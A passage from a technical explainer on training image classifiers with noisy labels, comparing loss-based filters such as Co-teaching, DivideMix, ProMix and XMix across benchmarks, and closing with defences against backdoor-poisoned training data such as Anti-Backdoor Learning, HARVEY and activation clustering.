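| 62.5% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 79.4% |

Dropping a larger share of the examples than the noise rate gave the best result. Ranking by loss is imperfect, so the lowest-loss half still contains wrong labels, and a stricter cut removes more of them. Dropping 75% left too few examples to train on. Overtrimming was almost as harmful here as undertrimming, although it did limited harm to the trimmed mean of delivery times.

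Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that a fixed drop rate also fits some batches badly. At 50% noise, a batch of 128 examples has 64 wrong labels on average, but 75 would not be unusual. A batch with 75 wrong labels has only 53 clean examples, so a filter that keeps 64 examples must keep at least 11 with wrong labels, however well it ranks them.

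A filter can remove more wrong labels from the kept set by requiring a low loss more than once. In *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, Lee and Chung (2019) argued that the loss on a memorised label is less stable than the loss on a label that fits a general pattern. Their best method keeps an example only if its loss is low in the current epoch and each of the previous four. On CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise, its final accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 75.0% for Co-teaching.

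### DivideMix

These filters discard images along with their suspect labels. At 80% noise, that removes most of the dataset, even though a mislabelled image is still useful for training. DivideMix removes only the suspect labels, then trains on all the images using semi-supervised learning. It also replaces the fixed drop rate with an estimated probability that each label is clean, and repeats the scoring and splitting at every epoch.

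Two networks first train normally on all the labels. This warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, long enough to learn the main patterns but ideally too short to memorise many wrong labels. Each network then computes its loss on every training example.

Next, DivideMix fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to these losses. This describes them as a blend of two bell curves, one centred on a low loss and the other on a high loss. The fitting procedure finds the mean, the standard deviation and the share of examples for each curve. If the shares are π₁ and π₂, and the heights of the curves at loss ℓ are N₁(ℓ) and N₂(ℓ), the posterior probability that an example belongs to the low-loss group is

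w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ)).

Take some invented losses. Half of the examples belong to a low-loss curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The other half belong to a high-loss curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A photograph labelled "cat" has a loss of 1.0, so the network gives "cat" a probability of about 37%. This loss is two standard deviations from both means, but the low-loss curve is three times as narrow and therefore three times as high at that point: 0.216 against 0.072. The posterior is

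w = (0.5 × 0.216) / (0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 0.072) = 0.75.

For a loss of 1.25, the heights are 0.018 and 0.133, and w falls to 0.12. DivideMix normally uses a threshold of 0.5, so it keeps the first photograph's label and discards the second's. Li, Socher and Hoi raised the threshold to 0.6 for tests at 90% noise.

The number w is reliable only to the extent that low loss means a correct label. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog in deep shade may have the same loss as a mislabelled one, and so may a picture that shows none of the classes. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a mixture jointly to three measurements: the network's average error on an example during training, the example's distance from the nearest cluster centre in feature space, and the share of its neighbours that carry a different label.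 On ImageNet-100, a 100-class dataset, the method caught at least 98% of wrong labels at a noise rate of 40%, but this recall figure does not measure how many difficult clean pictures it removed.

As in Co-teaching, each DivideMix network uses the split made by the other. Training then treats the two groups differently.

- **Examples that keep their labels.** DivideMix blends the given label with the network's own prediction, using w as the weight on the given label. A sharpening step then squares the blended probabilities and rescales them, so 80% cat and 20% dog becomes 94% cat and 6% dog.
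- **Examples that lose their labels.** The two networks' predictions are averaged over slightly altered copies of the image, and the sharpened average becomes a guessed label.

Finally, DivideMix uses a semi-supervised method called MixMatch. It blends random pairs of images, blends their labels in the same proportions, and trains on the results. Even in ordinary training without a filter, blending raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise from 79.4% to 87.1%.

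Li, Socher and Hoi removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, ordinary training reached 42.7% accuracy. A single network that split the data by its own losses and then used standard MixMatch reached 70.1%, and the full method reached 76.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting by loss and keeping the unlabelled images. The second network and the improved labels added about six points.

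DivideMix needs some tuning. These tests used a small validation set to help choose how much weight the guessed labels should have in training, and the best weight rose with the noise rate. Splitting the data took 17 of the roughly 46 seconds in each epoch. Sun and colleagues note that scoring the whole training set before every epoch becomes a burden for large datasets.

### Accuracy as the noise rate rises

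Two later methods build on the same idea. *ProMix* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) changed how the filter selects clean examples, and *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) added information from images that look alike. The table gives test accuracy under symmetric noise. The XMix figures are for its best variant, which builds on ProMix. All results above 90% noise come from Li, Lu and colleagues.

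| Noise rate | CIFAR-10: ordinary training, best epoch | CIFAR-10: DivideMix | CIFAR-10: ProMix | CIFAR-10: XMix | CIFAR-100: DivideMix | CIFAR-100: ProMix | CIFAR-100: XMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 96.1% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 94.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 69.4% | 75.2% |
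| 90% | 42.7% | 76.0% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 31.5% | 42.9% | 68.0% |
| 92% | – | 57.6% | 79.7% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 29.9% | 64.1% |
| 95% | – | 51.3% | 55.1% | 92.7% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 31.4% |
| 98% | – | 17.2% | 42.0% | 56.5% | – | – | – |

These noise rates count every label that was redrawn at random, including those that got the correct class by chance. About 19% of CIFAR-10 labels are therefore correct at 90% noise, and about 11.8% at 98% noise.

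DivideMix loses only three points on CIFAR-10 between 20% and 80% noise, then 17 points between 80% and 90%. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute such collapses to clean sets that are too small and too uneven across the classes. Their measurements of DivideMix's selections on CIFAR-10 give these approximate counts:

| Noise rate | Correctly labelled images selected | Mislabelled images selected | Test accuracy |
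|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,400 | 1,800 | 93.2% |
| 90% | 7,300 | 11,600 | 76.0% |
| 98% | 1,900 | 8,800 | 17.2% |

At 98% noise, the "clean" set has few right labels, and they make up 17% of it, not much better than the 11.8% in the raw data. But a shortage of right labels doesn't explain the fall in accuracy between 80% and 90% noise, since DivideMix selects nearly the same number of them at both rates. ProMix also scored 93.4% at 90% noise with only about 4,200 right labels among the 9,400 it selected.

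Class balance probably accounts for part of that difference. Networks learn some classes faster than others, so examples with those labels have lower losses. A single threshold for the whole dataset then selects too many examples from the easy classes and too few from the hard ones. A network trained on this selection tends to predict the easy classes too often for the unlabelled images, which makes the next selection more unbalanced.

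ProMix ranks examples by loss within each label and takes about the same number from each. If it selects half of CIFAR-10, it takes up to 2,500 images labelled "cat" and up to 2,500 labelled "ship", even if the ships all have lower losses. It then adds any other example whose label matches a highly confident prediction. A second output layer learns from the guessed labels, while the main one learns only from the selected examples, so wrong guesses are less likely to reinforce themselves. ProMix also trains for twice as many epochs as DivideMix in these comparisons, so balanced selection may not explain all of its improvement.

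Accuracy falls sooner on CIFAR-100 because each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. At 90% noise, a CIFAR-100 class has about 55 correctly labelled images, compared with 950 in CIFAR-10. The right label is easier to pick out by counting than in CIFAR-10, with a share of 10.9% against 0.9% for each wrong one, but the network can't use those counts until it learns which pictures belong together. It must learn this for 100 classes, including five kinds of tree, from a few dozen right labels each. If the warm-up produces a poor model, its losses do little to distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

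### What XMix adds

XMix finds similar images without using their labels. It starts with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and fine-tunes it on the target dataset. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and XMix finds the ten other images with the closest lists. Most of these neighbours should belong to the same class as the original image, however many labels are wrong.

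**Estimating the noise rate.** If labels are clean, neighbours usually have the same label, and noise makes agreement rarer. Suppose all neighbours truly share a class, there are C classes, and a share η of the labels is redrawn at random. The chance that two neighbours carry the same label is then

1/C + (1 − 1/C)(1 − η)².

With ten classes, two neighbours of the same true class share a label 32.5% of the time at 50% noise and 10.9% at 90%, compared with 10% for completely random labels. At 98% noise, the figure is 10.04%. That 0.04-percentage-point difference is about as large as the sampling error from the 500,000 pairs of neighbours in CIFAR-10, so an exact estimate isn't possible.

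XMix estimates only a broad noise band for each class, such as moderate or extreme, and sets its selection thresholds accordingly. Li, Lu and colleagues calibrated the estimate by adding known amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 and fitting a curve to the resulting rates of agreement. The CIFAR-10 scores are therefore not an independent test of this step, though XMix used the same calibration for the other datasets.

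XMix first selects low-loss examples, as its base method does. It then enlarges this clean set by checking each selected image's ten neighbours and adding those with the same label. In the class with the fewest selected images, it checks 20 neighbours per image.

At 90% noise, a dog correctly labelled "dog" has on average 1.9 neighbours with that label, all of them correctly labelled if the neighbours are all dogs. A horse wrongly labelled "dog" has on average only 0.9 neighbours with the same wrong label. The step therefore favours correct labels, but it also adds many wrong ones, and it runs out of correct labels to add before it runs out of wrong ones. At 98% noise, the averages are 1.2 and 1.0, so the step barely favours correct labels.

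On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, this enlarged ProMix's selection from about 9,400 images to 26,600. The number of correctly labelled images in it rose from 4,200 to 9,100, of the 9,500 in the dataset. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.9%, even though about two thirds of the enlarged set was mislabelled. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, about 34% of the selected images in each true class would have the right label and about 7% would have each wrong one, compared with 19% and 9% in the raw data. A filter for random noise can therefore leave many errors in place, as long as it widens the right label's lead and doesn't leave any class underrepresented.

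Adding neighbours helps little at low noise rates, because the loss already identifies most clean examples and some of the added neighbours are mislabelled. XMix has almost the same accuracy as ProMix at 20% and 50% noise.

For each image outside the clean set, XMix adds up the network's predictions for its ten neighbours, counting those in the clean set twice, and turns the total into a guessed label. A wrong prediction for one image then matters less, because the predictions for its neighbours outweigh it.

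Li, Lu and colleagues tested these parts on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, using the XMix variant that builds on DivideMix:

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DivideMix | 76.0% |
| XMix without the balanced, enlarged clean set | 82.3% |
| XMix with SimCLR in place of DINOv2 | 87.2% |
| XMix without labels guessed from neighbours | 90.1% |
| Full XMix | 91.2% |

The enlarged clean set matters most. Replacing DINOv2 with SimCLR, an older way of training an encoder without labels, lowers the score by four points but keeps most of the gain over DivideMix. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the encoder's strength is not the main reason for the improvement.

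That conclusion is reasonable at 90% noise, but the comparison doesn't cover higher rates, and XMix's lead over its base methods is largest at 92% and 95%. The encoder could matter more at these rates, where labels provide so little information. DivideMix trains only on the noisy dataset, while XMix also uses an encoder pretrained on a much larger one. A useful control would ignore the loss and give each image the most common label among its DINOv2 neighbours. UNICON, whose contrastive training a later section describes, reaches 50.6% on CIFAR-10 at 98% noise, only six points below the best XMix variant, so a method can get useful information from images with unreliable labels without an outside encoder.

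### Removing examples during training

DivideMix and its successors need two networks and a semi-supervised stage. Du (2025) tested *Step-E*, a much simpler filter that uses one network and gradually stops training on high-loss examples during a 60-epoch run.

1. Train on everything for the first 10 epochs.
2. At each later epoch, compute the loss on every training example and sort the examples by loss.
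3. Skip the highest-loss share for that epoch. This share rises steadily from zero to a chosen maximum at the end of training.

With a maximum of 45%, the filter skips 22.5% of the examples at epoch 35. It scores the whole set again each time, so a skipped example can come back if its loss falls.

Du tested Step-E on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by crowd workers, in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary training reached 43.3% accuracy, Step-E reached 50.4%, and training on the correct labels reached 60.5%. Step-E recovered about two fifths of the accuracy lost to label noise. Removing the highest-loss examples all at once, straight after the warm-up, reached only 43.9%, which suggests that the gradual schedule is important. The extra scoring made each epoch take 38% longer.

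By the end of one run, Step-E was skipping about 77% of the wrong labels. It was skipping 45% of the dataset in total, so it was also leaving out nearly a quarter of the correctly labelled images, or roughly 7,000. Du warns that these may include rare but valid cases, and that wrong labels with an easily learned pattern could have low losses and escape the filter.

The maximum share was the percentage of noisy labels that differed from the correct ones, plus five percentage points. A user without correct labels would have to guess this maximum. The training setup was also weak. In the comparison by Li, Lu and colleagues, DivideMix scored 71.1% on CIFAR-100N using the noisy labels, while Du's network reached 60.5% with clean ones. Step-E's seven-point gain might be smaller with a stronger training method.

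## Why does the kind of label error matter as much as the rate?

Loss-based filters rely on wrong labels being hard to fit. Random errors usually are, but real labelling mistakes are often plausible, so the network can learn them. Suppose a dataset contains many blurry pictures of cats labelled "dog". The network may learn that blurry, cat-like shapes are dogs and give one of these pictures a 60% chance of being a dog, for a loss of 0.5. A correctly labelled hairless dog looks unlike the other dogs, so the network might give it only a 20% chance, for a loss of 1.6. Any loss threshold that keeps the hairless dog also keeps the mislabelled cat.

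In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use training updates to explain why the kind of label error matters. Updates from random wrong labels partly cancel out. But if most mislabelled trucks are labelled "automobile", their updates reinforce each other, as updates from correct labels do, so the network fits the wrong labels quickly.

### Errors from degraded inputs

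CILN, a benchmark of degraded inputs by Islam and colleagues, has 90 settings, of which 45 use CIFAR-10, 30 use MNIST and 15 use Adult, a table of census records. In each setting, every input receives one kind of damage at a fixed strength, and a trained classifier, picked at random from several for each example, provides the label. The damage to CIFAR-10 images includes fog, motion blur and heavy compression, and makes between 8.3% and 75% of the labels wrong, depending on the setting.

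The table compares test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with labels from CILN and from PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which classifiers of varying quality label undamaged images. In every row, the networks trained on the original, undamaged images, so only the labels differ.

| Source of wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
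| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, moderate glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

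PL-IDN and CILN give similar results up to about 20% noise. Near 48%, ordinary training scores about three or four points lower on CILN than on PL-IDN, while Co-teaching scores more than 20 points lower. At that noise rate on CILN, Co-teaching does much worse than training without a filter.

The DivideMix results are harder to interpret. DivideMix trails ordinary training by 15 points even at 11% noise, although it scored 96.1% at 20% symmetric noise in its original tests. Each CILN setting for CIFAR-10 has only 22,500 images, and the training setup may not have suited DivideMix. Co-teaching's results are better evidence because it beat ordinary training in every comparison up to PL-IDN's highest noise rate.

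Islam and colleagues also measured how much the pattern of errors varies between images of the same class. The measure is zero if every dog image has the same chance of each wrong label. It was 0.152 for PL-IDN at its highest noise rate, 0.140 for loss of contrast and 0.171 for Gaussian noise. These values are close, so this variation can't by itself explain why Co-teaching failed on only one of the benchmarks.

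The bigger difference is how the errors are spread across classes. Under Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label show frogs. If the original classes are balanced, about 32% of all images are labelled "frog", and images wrongly labelled "frog" make up 24% of the dataset, which is about half of all the errors. In PL-IDN, the label whose share grows most is "truck", and by the same calculation it accounts for less than a quarter of the errors.

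If many kinds of picture are wrongly labelled "frog", a network soon learns to predict "frog" for them. The wrong labels then have low losses, while correct labels on similar pictures have higher ones. The separate peaks for correct and wrong labels in the distribution of losses merge, so the probabilities that DivideMix calculates from the losses no longer show which labels are correct. Co-teaching trains on the examples with the lowest losses, so it keeps the wrong "frog" labels.

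Islam and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to wrong labels that match the damaged picture. This fits the contrast setting, where Co-teaching's accuracy falls from 42.8% to 22.1% when it trains on the damaged images instead of the originals. But under Gaussian noise it scores about 45% with either version, so the filter can fail even when the network never sees the damage. Ambiguity in the original photographs isn't the main cause either. When the dataset included only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the damage, Co-teaching still reached only 46.4% under Gaussian noise, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training.

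It is less clear how often human errors look like this. In a comparison with labels from many people, mild weather effects and mild compression came closest to human disagreement. The severe settings, where the filters failed, matched it much less closely, though still better than PL-IDN at a similar noise rate. A different set of classifiers might also have overused different labels.

### Medical images at 50% and 90% noise

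*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests ten methods on seven medical datasets in a benchmark called LNMBench. One dataset, PathMNIST, has about 90,000 training images of tissue from bowel-cancer slides, sorted into nine classes.

To create instance-dependent noise, the researchers trained a classifier on clean images and used it to choose plausible wrong labels. If the classifier gave a tumour image probabilities of 60% tumour, 30% muscle and 10% fat, a wrong label would be "muscle" three times as often as "fat". The procedure sets each image's chance of being mislabelled at random around the chosen noise rate, so harder images aren't mislabelled more often, and only the choice of wrong label depends on the image.

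At 50% noise, most correct labels had lower losses than the wrong ones. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images and few others. At 90%, the network quickly fitted the wrong labels, so their losses became small too. The table gives test accuracy on PathMNIST. SCE uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels and doesn't filter the data.

| Method | 50% noise, epoch chosen on noisy validation labels | 50% noise, last five epochs | 90% noise, last five epochs |
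|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3% | 56.5% | 15.1% |
| SCE | 90.4% | 56.2% | 16.2% |
| Co-teaching | 89.6% | 86.5% | 15.5% |
| DivideMix | 88.4% | 82.4% | 7.7% |

The failure at 90% noise is not specific to the small-loss criterion. Errors here never land on the true class, so only 10% of labels are right. If 60% of the errors for a tissue type go to one similar class, that wrong label makes up 54% of that tissue's labels. A network that learns the most common pattern first will then learn the wrong answer, with or without a filter. At 50% noise, the same wrong label would make up only 30%, well below the right label's 50%.

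The experiment gave Co-teaching and three related methods the true noise rate, which they used to decide how many images to keep, while DivideMix had to work out the split between clean and noisy images from the losses. This advantage could be large, since Co-teaching scored nine points lower in its original MNIST test when it assumed a rate of 37.5% instead of the true 50%. Ma and colleagues note that the true rate is rarely available in practice. A fairer test would give every method that needs a rate the same imperfect estimate.

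The ranking also depends on when training stops. Co-teaching beats SCE by 30 points over the last five epochs, but SCE is slightly ahead when the epoch is chosen using a validation set with noisy labels. Much of Co-teaching's apparent advantage over SCE at 50% noise therefore comes from protection against training for too long. Noisy validation labels can also provide that protection, as long as the right label is still the most common one.

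### The same rate with different errors

The term "instance-dependent" often covers both which images are mislabelled and which wrong labels they get. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) separated the two in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. They changed the labels of the CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients in a separate network, which are roughly the hardest images, but picked the new labels at random. With 25% of labels changed, a wrongly labelled image had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one in 93% of random pairs. Loss still separated wrong labels from correct ones well, even though the errors were on hard images, because random labels remained difficult to fit.

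Their experiments kept a quarter of the images and trained only on those. Three small networks first trained for 20 epochs and ranked every image by loss, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The paper then compares several ways of choosing the subset:

- **Total rank variance (TRV)** scores an image as r(1 − r), where r is its average rank. An image at 0.95 scores about 0.05 and one at 0.6 scores 0.24, so the rule keeps images of middling difficulty.
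- **Rank disagreement** keeps images that the three networks rank very differently.
- **AUM** keeps images whose given label leads the other classes by the largest average margin during training, which are mostly easy ones.

| Label errors | Random quarter | TRV | Rank disagreement | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, artificial | 74.7% | 85.9% | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| 40%, artificial | 65.3% | 80.3% | 70.9% | 76.8% |
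| 50%, artificial | 57.6% | 65.1% | 51.9% | over 76% |
| 40%, human | 62.3% | 66.8% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

As the rate of artificial errors rises, more of them fall in the middle ranks. Wrong labels make up 3.6% of TRV's subset at 25% contamination, 19% at 40% and 47% at 50%. AUM's subset stays almost free of them throughout, and AUM overtakes TRV at 45% contamination.

The two rows at 40% have almost the same error rate, but TRV is the best of the three rules on artificial errors and the worst on human ones. A third of its subset is mislabelled when the errors are human, compared with a fifth when they are artificial. This is probably because people choose plausible wrong labels, which are only moderately hard for networks to fit.

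The cleanest subset wasn't the most useful either. At 25% contamination, ranking images by DivideMix's probability of a correct label gave a subset with only 0.05% wrong labels, but the network trained on it reached 77.4%, well below TRV's 85.9%. The subset contained mostly easy pictures, so the network learned little about the boundaries between classes. On Food-101, a set of food photographs whose labels are often ambiguous, a network trained on the half of the images AUM selected scored 4.9 points below one trained on a random half.

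### Correct labels with high losses

Filtering can remove entire classes. DermaMNIST contains photographs of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. Ma and colleagues found that, at only 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image in two classes early in training. The network had seen few examples of these lesions, so their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Accuracy on both classes was zero. Overall accuracy was 73.1%, against 80.0% for ordinary training, so the average gave little sign of how badly the filter had failed on these two classes.

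Results were similar with real clinical labels. Community health workers labelled one set of retinal photographs, and experts later supplied the reference labels. Ordinary training ended at 46.4% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for the Co-teaching filter and 41.1% for the DivideMix filter. Ordinary training also beat both filters on another retinal dataset and on chest X-rays.

Ma and colleagues then modified DISC, a filter that also relabels some of the images it rejects. They gave each class its own selection threshold, softened the labels during warm-up and added a term to the loss. Accuracy on the first retinal dataset rose from 45.2% to 57.2%. They tested the three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the class thresholds contributed.

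Pan and colleagues propose confidence tracking, a way to find correctly labelled examples among those with high loss from how the model's predictions change during training. For a dog image that is correctly labelled but hard to classify, the probability of "dog" may still be only 30% after several epochs, but it usually rises faster than that of any other class. For a cat image labelled "dog", the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" may both rise at first, with "cat" rising faster.

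The method subtracts the probability of each other class from that of the given label and records these gaps at every epoch. It then applies the Mann–Kendall trend test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is larger. Over ten epochs there are 45 pairs. If the gap rises in 38 and falls in 7, the difference is

S = 38 − 7 = 31.

Without a trend, S would have a standard deviation of √125 ≈ 11.2. The test statistic is (31 − 1)/11.2 = 2.7, above the cut-off of 2.33 for a 1% significance level. If an example's gaps to all the other classes pass, it joins the examples the ordinary filter has already selected. Since the test uses only the order of the values, a slow but steady rise counts as much as a fast one.

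On CIFAR-100, Pan and colleagues added this test to a filter that, like DivideMix, fits a two-part mixture to the losses. On average, the share of correctly labelled images that the filter rejected fell from 31% to 18%, and the selected set stayed almost as pure. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8% at 40% asymmetric noise, from 60.2% to 62.7% with human labelling errors, and from 64.0% to 65.2% at 50% symmetric noise. The gains were smaller for full DivideMix, which already trains on the images whose labels it rejects. For example, its accuracy on a web-collected food dataset rose from 86.5% to 86.8%.

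Confidence tracking assumes that the right label is more common than any single wrong one. If most blurry cat images are labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" will rise fastest for them, and confidence tracking will accept the errors. CILN's settings with one heavily overused label would be a good test of this limit.

### What to check before using a loss-based split

The most direct check is to inspect a random sample by hand and compare the losses of the right and wrong labels. The sample should cover the whole range of losses, not only the suspect examples.

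*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) shows how poorly loss can separate correct labels from wrong ones. The experiments used a small classifier trained on features from a frozen DINOv2, the image encoder that XMix also uses. The loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by at least 53%, rising to 61% at 40% asymmetric noise. With a 61% overlap, the share of wrong labels that a loss threshold misses and the share of correct labels that it removes must add up to at least 61%, so catching 80% of the wrong labels would mean discarding at least 41% of the correct ones.

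The same comparison is useful within each class, because good separation in a large class can hide the loss of a small one. Label counts are an easier warning sign to check. If 32% of the labels are "frog" when about 10% should be, many of the mislabelled examples have probably been assigned to that class. If a class has almost disappeared after filtering, it needs inspection before training continues.

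Horváth and colleagues describe a check that needs no verified labels. It involves training a few small networks briefly, then counting the examples whose given label receives a probability below 50% from every network. In a test with 25% artificial errors, this flagged 23% of the dataset. It caught 80% of the wrong labels, and 88% of the flagged labels were wrong. But the count will miss plausible errors that the networks have already learned, so a low count doesn't prove that the labels are clean.

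The share of wrong labels in the selected subset can also depend on when the scores are computed. When Horváth and colleagues ranked images by how much eight networks disagreed, wrong labels made up 3.4% of the selected subset at epoch 10 and 20.9% at epoch 30. Repeating the split at several epochs shows whether the selection is stable, although a stable selection can still be wrong.

Finally, the filter should beat two simple alternatives when tested on a small set of verified examples: ordinary training stopped at its best validation epoch, and training on a random subset as large as the one the filter keeps. Co-teaching would have failed the first comparison on the skin lesions, and AUM would have failed the second on Food-101.

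## How are deliberately planted examples found in a model's features?

The small-loss criterion can fail completely against backdoors, because networks often learn backdoor poisons faster than clean examples. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to pictures of various animals and vehicles and labels them all "ship". A network must learn about hulls, masts and water to recognise a real ship, but it only has to link the square to "ship" to fit the poisons. The poisons soon have some of the lowest losses in the dataset, so a filter such as Co-teaching would keep them and discard difficult clean pictures.

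*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 10% of the training images. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster when more images were poisoned. This may explain why Shen and Sanghavi, whose training set had only 250 backdoored images, found that the model learned the clean images first.

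### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues found that reversing the filter, so that it drops the examples with the lowest losses, doesn't work. Some poisons have high losses even when the poisons' average loss is low, and the ones the filter misses may be enough, since two of the attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. If training runs past about 20 epochs, many clean images have low losses too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples, then uses a few of the poisons to make the network unlearn the backdoor.

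1. Early in training, ABL sets a loss threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label. Above the threshold, training lowers an example's loss as usual. Below it, training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while the losses on poisons fall so fast that they end up well below it.
2. Once the average loss levels off, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.
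3. For the rest of training, ABL minimises the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%.

If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisons, the isolated set holds at most 500, so at least 4,500 stay in the main training set. ABL can still work because each term in step 3 is an average. If all the isolated examples are poisons, the trigger is present in 100% of the examples averaged in the second term but only 9% of those in the first. The push to unlearn the trigger is then about 11 times as strong as the push to keep it. With half the dataset poisoned, it is still about twice as strong, and Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even then.

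Later tests of ABL were less favourable. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ran it against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. ABL cut the attack success rate below 7% for five of them, but left it at 56% for WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Average accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. ABL probably isolated some clean images and unlearned those too. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the Blend attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time.

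### HARVEY and the backdoored reference model

Zhao and Wressnegger propose HARVEY, a filter that removes poisoned examples instead of unlearning them. It trains a reference model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then uses that model to identify the poisoned examples.

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs and split the dataset in half by loss. If 10% of the data are poisons and all of them fall in the low-loss half, they make up 20% of that half.
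2. Train a new reference model on the low-loss half, while raising its loss on the other half. Then split the whole dataset again, treating an example as poisoned if the reference model gives its label a probability above 50%. The lower-loss half of these suspects becomes the next training set.
3. Repeat step 2 for several rounds. In one test the split settled after about ten.
4. By now, the suspects include many clean images from the attacker's target class, because they have the same label as the poisons. Use the reference model from the first round to pick these out and restore them.
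5. Discard the remaining suspects and train the final model on everything else.

In the CIFAR-10 tests with the same 18-layer network, HARVEY caught at least 98.5% of the poisons in every attack and kept attack success below 2%. Accuracy averaged 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. Precision averaged only 66%, so with 5,000 poisons HARVEY would also discard about 2,600 clean images, or roughly 6% of the clean data. The procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

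Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of this success to splitting the data with the loss C(1 − p) instead of the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to an example's label and C is a constant. When they used the ordinary loss, accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90%. But both losses fall as p rises, so they rank examples in the same order. The drop probably came from the choice of threshold. The threshold for the ordinary loss was 5.0, which treats an example as poisoned if p is above 0.7%, while the threshold for C(1 − p) corresponds to 50%. A fair comparison would set the threshold for the ordinary loss at 0.69, which also corresponds to 50%.

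HARVEY's main tests used many poisons, making up 10% of the dataset, or half of the target class for the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The method also needs the poisons to have low losses at the start. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found two attacks whose poisons don't. One was a partial backdoor, whose trigger works only on inputs from a chosen class, such as aeroplanes. Its poisons often had higher losses than the clean images. The other was Narcissus, a clean-label attack that succeeded 98% of the time with 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Its poisons had higher losses than the clean images throughout training.

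A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell whether to suspect examples with low losses or high ones. Defenders can instead examine how the network represents each example.

### Activation clustering

The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's features, and the output layer uses them to choose a class. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The network learns to give these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, so the features of the two groups may differ. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for this difference.

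1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the features of every training example.
2. Group the examples by label and reduce the features in each group to a smaller number of dimensions.
3. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearer centre is as small as possible.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

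Step 4 is necessary because k-means splits any class into two clusters, even one with no poisons. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests. The simplest uses cluster size. Clean classes tend to split about evenly, so a cluster with much less than half of the class is suspect.

A second test, the silhouette score, measures how well separated the clusters are. If a point's average distance is a to the others in its own cluster and b to those in the other cluster, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. If the average score for a class is above a threshold, set between 0.10 and 0.15, the defender flags the smaller cluster.

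The third test retrains the network without one cluster, then uses the new network to classify the examples in that cluster. If it classifies most of the cluster's "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, they are probably poisons. Each test requires an extra training run.

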